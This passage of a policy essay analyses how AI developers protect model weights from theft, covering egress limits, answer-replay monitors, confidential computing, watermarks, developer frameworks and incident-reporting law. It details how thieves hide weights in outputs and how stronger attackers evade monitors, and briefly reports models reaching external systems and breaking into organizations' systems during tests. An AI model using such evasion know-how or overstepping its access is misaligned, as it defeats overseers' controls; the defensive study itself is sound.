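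Basing scrutiny on what people can access and what they do is fairer, and probably more effective, than basing it on nationality. For example, a rule requiring everyone to disclose outside business roles would cover a role at a startup in Beijing or in San Francisco. Clearances at ISL5 make this approach harder, because US security clearances are generally open only to citizens. The study allows an equivalent verification process, which could let a developer keep trusted foreign researchers.

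Tools for catching thieves also catch whistleblowers, and this objection to them is the hardest to answer. An employee who tells a regulator about a dangerous model may have opened unusual documents and contacted outsiders, which is the behavior monitoring software is built to detect. A canary trap can identify that employee as easily as it can identify a spy. Even if the company never punishes anyone, staff may keep quiet because they expect to be identified.

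The study includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, one level before behavioral monitoring, and that order seems right. A developer can set up a reporting channel that neither managers nor the security team can read, and state in its confidentiality agreements that staff may contact regulators. It can also forbid investigators from using security logs to identify someone who made a protected report. However, employees have to trust the company to follow this rule, because it controls the logs. The rule would be more credible if an outside body could inspect how the company used the logs.

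Strict controls on the weights do little to prevent whistleblowing, since an employee can describe a danger without copying the model. Compartments are a bigger problem, because an employee who sees only one part of a project may not recognize that the whole is dangerous. A developer could give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment. That would weaken the strict separation at ISL5 and make those reviewers valuable targets for spies, but without them the developer might not notice a danger that no single team could see.

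## If an intruder reaches the weights, can they still be kept from leaving?

Access controls and insider-threat programs sometimes fail, so a developer also has to plan for an intruder who controls a server that holds a model's weights. The intruder still has to get a very large file out. The developer can slow the transfer enough that someone is likely to notice, and can encrypt the weights so that a stolen copy is useless on machines the developer hasn't approved.

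### How long a theft takes

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text written by language models, explains why egress limits (caps on outgoing data) work. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever method they used.

A careful intruder will hide pieces of the weights in traffic that is supposed to leave, such as the model's answers to users, so only a fraction of the outgoing data is stolen. The time needed to steal all the weights is their total size divided by the rate at which the hidden data leaves.

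Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and an intruder can send out 1 megabyte a second without being noticed. Stealing the whole model would take 23 days, or 1.4 days if the intruder first compressed it to a sixteenth of its size.

Suppose also that the security team has a 2 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. The intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.98 raised to the number of days the theft takes, which is 63 percent for the full file and 97 percent for the compressed one. The table shows what happens if the developer lowers the hidden rate.

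| Hidden data rate | Full 2-terabyte model | Model compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days, 63% chance of success | 1.4 days, 97% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days, 1% | 14 days, 75% |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years, almost 0% | 145 days, 5% |

Better detection helps about as much as a lower transfer rate. If the team had a 20 percent chance of noticing each day, a thief taking the compressed file at 1 megabyte a second would succeed 72 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent that would result from cutting the transfer rate tenfold instead. With both improvements, the thief's chance would fall to 4 percent.

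### How small a stolen model can be

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a fuller version of this calculation for a thief who hides data in a model's answers and collects it through accounts on the public service:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days the theft takes, and M is the size of the model. E is the amount of output each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The compression term, c, is the compressed size divided by the original size, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16. The paper calls c a "multiplicative reduction," which could be read as 16, but using 16 in the formula would make compression slow the theft down. If p is the daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

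The paper's example is a model about the size of GPT-4, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that a thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, hides data in at most a tenth of the output and compresses the model 32-fold. Using the upper limits of those assumptions, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
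| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding images and voice to a model's text output makes stealing the weights about 1,000 times faster, a larger effect than that of compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send out finished images and audio. An intruder on the weight servers could then get data out only through the small flow of text between the two groups.

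The evidence for heavy compression is weaker than it might appear from these tables. Developers normally compress a model so that it runs cheaply and still works well, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2-1.5B, a very small open model. It originally scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 percent. After compression from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and some retraining, it scored 54.9 percent. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model that started from random weights scored only 25.6 percent after the same retraining, so retraining alone couldn't have produced the result.

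A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at only sevenfold compression, though it also got much less retraining. The most alarming figure in the paper is 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, but the researchers measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked.

A developer setting an egress limit should still assume that a thief can compress the model a lot, because the developer can't know the thief's methods. In 2024, RAND advised treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. Models compressed to 4 bits per weight already worked fairly well. RAND also warned that some models consist of many specialized parts, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Brown and colleagues instead assume that part of a model is worth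 far less than all of it.

The formula leaves out some factors that could make the theft harder. It assumes the same daily chance of detection however fast the thief works, though a faster theft would probably be easier to notice. It also ignores the computation needed to compress the model on the compromised server, which might trigger an alarm.

### The dispute over rate limits

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

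Both groups could be right about different systems. The output-limited server that RAND suggests for researchers might send out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need 18 years to copy out a 1-terabyte model, even after compressing it 16-fold. A researcher who only needs charts and test scores might rarely notice the limit.

Outgoing data is much harder to limit on a popular public service. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, about 3 terabytes leave the service daily, almost as much as the 3.6-terabyte model in the example above. A cap just high enough for that text would force a thief to hide the weights among real answers, but it couldn't stop the theft by itself.

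Compressing answers before they leave lets a defender lower the cap without cutting off users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses much better than model weights, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. The paper also suggests a design in which the most capable model never writes to users. A weaker model writes the full answer and asks the stronger one a limited number of questions. If the stronger model returned only ten yes-or-no answers per request, a million requests would produce 1.25 megabytes. But the weaker model would have to understand the problem well enough to ask useful questions.

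Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if the security team never detects the intruder. An intruder who controls the server's software could turn off a software limit. To make a tight cap practical, they suggest moving systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area, or processing results there and sending out only what people need. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and that a developer otherwise needs other controls.

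Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit the flow of data out of its systems. Its security systems could then block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, but it hoped eventually to set them so low that removing a model before being detected would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems. Setting up the controls also required the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

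A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. It also needs exceptions for authorized copies of a whole model. An intruder who could imitate one of these transfers wouldn't need to hide anything, so each exception needs the same approvals as the copy itself.

### Replaying answers to find hidden data

If an intruder has to hide stolen data in a model's answers, the developer can check whether the model would have given those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with a second server that the intruder doesn't control. This is a form of inference verification, where "inference" means running a trained model.

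It works because a model's randomness is repeatable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is and uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so another server with the same model, request and seed should choose almost exactly the same tokens.

The proposed system has three steps:

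1. The server that passes answers to users records every request, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample from the log and replays it on a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ from the replay more than honest answers do.

Answers that haven't been tampered with can differ too, because computers round numbers as they calculate. The result can depend on the order of the calculations, which changes with the number of requests a server is handling. In the experiments, these rounding errors could change which token was chosen only about 2 percent of the time. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide data within that variation.

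Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 real user prompts for each. For a model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the answers' data capacity without being detected. They estimate that if a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

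That calculation doesn't allow for compression. If a thief could shrink the model 16-fold, the 200 days would fall to less than two weeks. But the 0.5 percent is an upper limit, and the researchers expect a real intruder to achieve much less.

Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it. The verification server already has the complete answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another, which is typically three to ten times faster. It doesn't need to check every answer, as long as the intruder can't predict which ones it will check.

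The paper distinguishes thefts by speed. If 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the model, the theft could end before anyone can respond. If the theft takes days or weeks, the security team has a chance to step in, and if it takes years, the model may no longer be worth having. Replaying answers can force a careful thief to go slowly, but it helps less against one who doesn't mind being detected and expects to finish before anyone responds. To stop that thief, the developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check, although users would have to wait longer.

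The method also depends on the verification server and the log staying secure. An intruder who got into the verification server could make it approve everything. The method covers only the model's answers, so it would miss someone who copied the weights to a laptop. Rinberg and colleagues say the method can't protect a model's weights without other defenses.

### When a difference should raise an alarm

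Rinberg and colleagues showed how to rate individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, but left developers to decide how many bad ratings should trigger an alarm. This is difficult because small error rates add up. If the system wrongly flags 0.01 percent of legitimate tokens, 250 answers of 300 tokens each will produce seven or eight false flags on average.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this by combining evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

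1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer differs suspiciously from its replay, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers differ this way. λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers.

Suppose q is 10 percent and λ is 4. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 4.6, and an ordinary one multiplies it by 0.6. If 10 percent of answers are suspicious, as on an honest server, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If half of them are suspicious, the score nearly triples every two answers and passes 200 after about 11 answers.

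The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. For a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, the chance of reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another half percent for the chance that they estimated q too low, so the total risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The real monitor averages seven such scores, which cover different degrees of mismatch.

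The tests covered four open models and two kinds of attacker. Only the stronger attacker knows the seed, so it can make its changes look more like honest errors, and it can hide less data to attract less attention. The table shows the results over 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each setting.

| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before alarm | Stronger attacker at its slowest: caught | Stronger attacker at its fastest: caught |
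|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

In these tests, the monitor caught the weaker attacker every time and raised no false alarms. The researchers also tried the older token ratings, raising an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. That rule missed the weaker attacker every time and raised false alarms on nearly every honest sequence. The comparison is a little harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed that rule, but it shows why the choice of rule matters.

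The stronger attacker mostly escaped on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On honest servers, these two models differed from their replays on about 1.7 percent of tokens, compared with about 0.5 percent for the other two, so the attacker was harder to detect on them. They send each token through only some of their parts, and small rounding errors may change which parts they use. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that this is the cause.

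These misses are less worrying than they look when the file is large. The fastest attack that completely escaped the monitor carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need about 16 trillion tokens, or about 55 billion answers of 300 tokens, to remove a 1-terabyte model compressed 16-fold. The experiment ran for only 250 answers and used only 125 honest ones to estimate q. A large developer could use millions of honest answers, which would let it set q closer to the true rate and notice smaller changes. But an attacker who stayed within the honest rate could still avoid building up evidence against themselves.

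Small secrets are much harder to protect this way. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens at the same rate, or around 28 answers.

Developers can make the stronger attack harder by keeping the seed off the server that runs the model, for example by having a separate machine choose the tokens. Both tested attacks also needed the service to report the probabilities of alternative tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say Anthropic's main interface doesn't report these probabilities, but they think an attack could still work without them, at a lower rate.

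### Encrypted weights and attestation

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the operating system could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in protected hardware whose memory even the machine's operator can't read.

The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service called a key broker holds the key. Before releasing the key, the broker requires attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of what it is and what software it's running. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how this works in the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026:

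1. The program that will run the model asks the key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if required, produce signed evidence that covers the challenge, a fingerprint of the program, and a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is recent.
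4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can open it. If anything doesn't match, it withholds the key.

The challenge stops an intruder from reusing old evidence. If an intruder adds a command that copies the weights, the program's fingerprint changes, so the program won't get the key.

Attestation shows which program is running, but an approved program can still have flaws. An intruder who exploits a flaw after the broker has released the key might be able to make the program output the weights. Confidential computing therefore works best with a restricted interface and an egress limit. *AI Security Priorities* includes limits on input and output in its description of the technology.

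The experts disagreed about rate limits but overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, which RAND reported many of them independently raised as a strategic next step. In mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use. Two years later, the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures. Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into regular use for running models.

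*AI Security Priorities* found a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chip makers had no common format for attestation. Developers needed better tools for managing large numbers of keys, and ways to investigate an incident without looking inside the protected area, because hardware that hides the weights can also hide an intruder's activity from the security team. Most work so far had focused on running finished models, although training also produces valuable checkpoints.

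### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing encrypts data moving between the main processor and the graphics chip (GPU), but the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026). The chip controls which programs can read that memory, and encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. Someone who can probe the chip physically or get around its built-in software might still be able to read the weights.

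By one estimate, confidential computing already makes responses about 10 to 20 percent slower, and most models reportedly run without it. It also has to cover every machine a model runs on, because an attacker can target any machine that lacks the protection.

Researchers have published attacks on GPUs that lack confidential computing. In one, called Hermes, an attacker who could listen to traffic between the processor and the GPU reconstructed a neural network exactly. In another, called TunnelS, an attacker used modified driver software on another machine to copy a GPU's memory while the model kept running. Confidential computing encrypts the traffic that Hermes depends on and restricts access to the memory that TunnelS copies, so these attacks are mainly reasons to use it. Pogorelec notes that researchers have also documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

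CloakLM is a program that makes copied GPU memory harder to use. Normally, a model's weights sit in long, orderly blocks, which help a thief work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM scatters the weights and regularly moves them, while keeping them accessible to the running model. It needs no new hardware and had no measurable effect on response times in the tests.

In about eight hours, Jain and colleagues could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. They tested only their own method of putting the pieces together, and a well-funded attacker might find a better one. They say their goal is to make theft harder, and accept that someone with full physical control of a chip can always recover some data.

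CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system is secure, because an intruder who controls it could look up where the weights are. The program is therefore useful against a dishonest data center employee or another customer of the same cloud company, but wouldn't stop the intruder described at the start of this section.

### Sending a model to someone else's machines

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, which normally means giving them the weights. The Weight Custody Manifest would let a developer send an encrypted file that only approved hardware can unlock, and the developer could withdraw permission later. It might have prevented the Mistral leak, because the file the customer's employee posted would have been useless without the key.

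There is little public evidence of how well the standard works. OPAQUE says it carried out the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the downloadable demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Pogorelec reports that passing its 91 tests confirms only that the code's logic works. The tests skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. A developer would need to test the standard on its own hardware before trusting it with a valuable model.

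The standard also can't detect that an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key. The attacker could sign false evidence with it, and the broker would see a valid signature. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to hardware in guarded buildings, but that would exclude some of the customers the standard is meant for.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more ambitious solution called a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations itself. Existing confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, so engineers would have much less to check. Nobody has yet designed an interface that gives useful answers and provably reveals little about the weights.

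### Tracing a copy that gets out

If the weights do leave, a watermark can help the developer trace their source. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in a copy's weights that records when and where the developer made the copy. If each data center has a differently marked copy, investigators can use the mark in a stolen model that appears online to identify which data center it came from.

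The watermark holds 128 bits and takes about a tenth of a second to add to one layer of a model. The researchers could still read it without errors after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it, and heavy compression would change the weights much more than this training did.

Other attempts to protect the weights themselves were less successful. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another defense regularly rearranged the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. It failed in a test on one layer because an attacker could undo the rearrangement, though recovering a whole model that way seemed much harder.

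A watermark has so few drawbacks that a developer has little reason not to use one. But the developer needs the stolen copy to read the watermark. Getting that copy is possible if the thief posts the model online, as happened with Mistral's watermarked model, but very unlikely if a government runs it in secret.

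## What do developers promise, what does the law require, and is it enough?

Developers mostly decide for themselves which of these defenses to use. The largest ones publish safety frameworks, which describe the protections they will add as their models become more dangerous. California requires such a framework, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state's law sets a minimum level of security. The European Union's code of practice goes further and calls for developers to specify which kinds of attackers they are defending against.

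### Which attackers the frameworks cover

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In early 2025, meeting the standard required a model to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal its weights. The only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from this promise were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

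On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, the company widened the exclusion to cover all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request it.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. The weapons scenario that worried Anthropic involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards for everyone, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model. For models that automate AI research, it saw sabotage by the AI systems themselves as the main danger.

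The argument about weapons is not very convincing, because one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, even if only a few people could do it. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so ASL-3 covers less than the similar name suggests. The exclusion is also vague about cloud companies, where very few staff have permission to open a customer's weights but many more can physically reach the machines that process them.

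Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 when a model reaches either of two thresholds. The first is the ability to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The second is the ability to automate AI research, for example by doing the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. At the second threshold, the recommendations also cover insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive.

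Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations even if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It will delay its work if it has a clear lead in developing such a model, or if all its competitors have strong protections and its own lag behind. Otherwise, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, presumably with the same exclusion for insiders.

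Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the rewrite preserves the policy's original goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing what is left as a promise to make good arguments, with Anthropic deciding which ones are good. That criticism seems fair for security, since outsiders can no longer point to a future standard that Anthropic has to meet. But the old promise was also less firm than it looked, since Anthropic changed the standard a week before applying it.

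OpenAI doesn't name the attackers it expects to stop. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that High capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement trigger security controls, but that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to Critical ones.

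That gap has become more important. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. The company was also preparing another version of the framework.

OpenAI wrote its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU law. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases," when a model might get around human oversight. Its security measures, however, cover unreleased weights.

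Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its September 2025 framework recommended about level 2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommended level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that automate it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google has since raised the level to 2+ for three types of capability and begun tracking models before they reach its red lines. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Google published in October, assesses the model against both the earlier thresholds and the red lines. RAND's scale has no level 2+, so the extra protection depends on what Google adds to level 2. RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders.

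In its February 2025 framework, Meta does not specify which attackers it aims to stop. For models that pose a critical risk, it promises to limit access to a small number of experts and to protect against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its August 2025 framework, published a few months after an employee leaked a key to its private models, xAI promises security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Both frameworks were published before California's law took effect, so they may not be the companies' latest promises.

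| Developer | Attackers it aims to stop | What it excludes or leaves open | Unreleased and internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Most attackers, for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Risk reports cover the internal models that pose the greatest new risks. |
| OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | None named; security controls start at High | Its response to Critical capabilities | Critical models need safeguards during development. Risk assessments cover some internal use. |
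| Google DeepMind (2025, raised in 2026) | Depends on the RAND level, from 2+ to 4 | At level 2, insiders, criminal syndicates and states | It reviews large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. |
| Meta (2025) | None named | Measures that aren't commercially practicable | It limits who can use a high-risk model in development. |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state actors | States | It mainly discusses released models. |

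### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Because "unreleased" applies to the weights, the duty seems to cover a model that anyone can use through an API but nobody can download.

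SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer that promised little and kept its promise would comply, while one that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 might not. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

The law is stronger on internal use. A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This means state officials can learn about the dangers of a model the public has never heard of. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

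New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

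The code's security chapter is the most specific of these texts. A developer must set a security goal that covers outside non-state attackers, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The code lists measures such as a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption, a review of access permissions at least every six months, and independent security reviews. A developer can substitute other measures that achieve the same goal. OpenAI's governance framework groups its measures under nearly the same headings, which suggests that the code at least affects what companies write down.

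Anthropic's commitments under the code may go further than its own policy, because the code requires the security goal to cover insiders, while the policy's ASL-3 standard excludes the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed its policy, so the published policy may understate what Anthropic has to do in Europe.

### Would anyone have to report the Mythos incident?

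Anthropic seems to have published an account of the April incident in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes it. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

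The Next Web doesn't connect this case with the one Bloomberg reported, but the vendors, month and two-week period all match. If they are the same case, Anthropic didn't discover the access on its own, and the contractors used a flaw to get the key instead of lending out an ordinary login. The missing filters would also make the incident more serious than the reports of simple websites suggested.

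SB 53 wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the April incident, because it fit none of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury." In April, nobody accessed the weights and there is no report of an injury. The other three are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

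On a plain reading of California's law, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of its best model's weights until someone was hurt. This is a serious weakness because a report is most useful while officials can still look for the thief or warn likely victims. If a foreign government used the weights in secret, California might never receive a report.

The New York legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included both the theft of weights and the unauthorized use of a model, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters might have met that test. The amended law follows California's approach, so it probably wouldn't cover that access, and it wasn't yet in force when the access occurred.

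| Text | Unauthorized use without theft | Theft of weights with no known injury | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report, on a plain reading | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Same condition | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably no report | Probably no report | 72 hours |
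| EU code of practice | Report only if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Report | 5 days |

Whether the incident called for a report is least certain under the EU code, which asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches and gives the theft of weights as an example. Anthropic could argue that a few contractors using one API key didn't amount to a serious breach. A regulator could reply that the contractors had access to an unusually dangerous model. It is also debatable whether the EU rules cover a preview limited to selected partners.

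A better rule would require developers to report any unauthorized use of a model they restrict because of its dangerous abilities. It could exempt cases of stolen keys for public models, which would otherwise flood regulators with reports. The reports could stay confidential until the developer had blocked the way the unauthorized users got in.

### How secure are the developers now?

The public evidence on developers' security consists of estimates and companies' descriptions of their own work, with no measurements. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible." Anthropic cited that judgment when it explained its 2026 rewrite. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were at about SL2.

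The lack of confirmed weight thefts in the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't measure how well developers' defenses work, because it doesn't show how many capable attackers tried.

The best public evidence of progress since 2024 comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it set a goal of exploring what its work would look like under "extreme security," including isolated networks and matching physical protection. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in May the company postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

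By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. It had listed the controls it needed and begun implementing them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had postponed the physical security work. The company had also built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from the right set of weights. This is mainly meant to detect secretly altered models, though such checks can also help reveal hidden data. So far the related work has caught one harmless error.

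There has been real progress toward SL5, but it is still a long way off. A draft SL5 standard now exists, confidential computing is closer to regular use, and at least one developer has tried working under stricter isolation. None of the developers has said publicly that it meets even SL4.

In the October version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) hopes its models will remain highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but says it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers." That seems honest, since attackers adapt. It also means that the company is publicly promising a level of effort on security rather than protection against particular attackers.

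### Why outsiders can check so little

Companies publish lists of their security controls but leave out the details that would show whether they work, because a full description would help attackers. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security measures it planned for ASL-3, including fake model weights to catch intruders, but described the plans as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). Readers can't tell from such a list how many copies of the weights a control covers or how many people can bypass it.

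The developer may not know about its own gaps either. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging that should have sent suspicious conversations for review.

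Anthropic did not consider those platforms in its February risk report. After finding the gap, it searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from very low to low. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction. However, outside readers of the February report could not have noticed the omission, and Anthropic now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist elsewhere.

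Independent reviewers could see more than the public does. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, can request a review at other times, but hadn't done so by August. Anthropic also pays for an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether they worked. At least 200 employees can read the full risk reports and could object if the public version were misleading, but they aren't independent of the company.

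Members of Congress have also struggled to get full answers. After Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions the company hadn't fully answered, including which models and dates the review covered and whether Anthropic could confirm there were no other incidents. A company could give such details to officials privately, even if it may have good reasons not to publish them.

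Security certificates help somewhat. Outside auditors check OpenAI, for example, against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two common standards for managing information security. These audits show that a company has controls and follows them, but they weren't designed to establish whether a state intelligence service could steal a model. A more useful test would be for a government team to attack a developer's systems, with the developer's permission, and report to a regulator which RAND level the defenses reached. The level could be published without revealing the flaws the team found.

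### How much security is enough?

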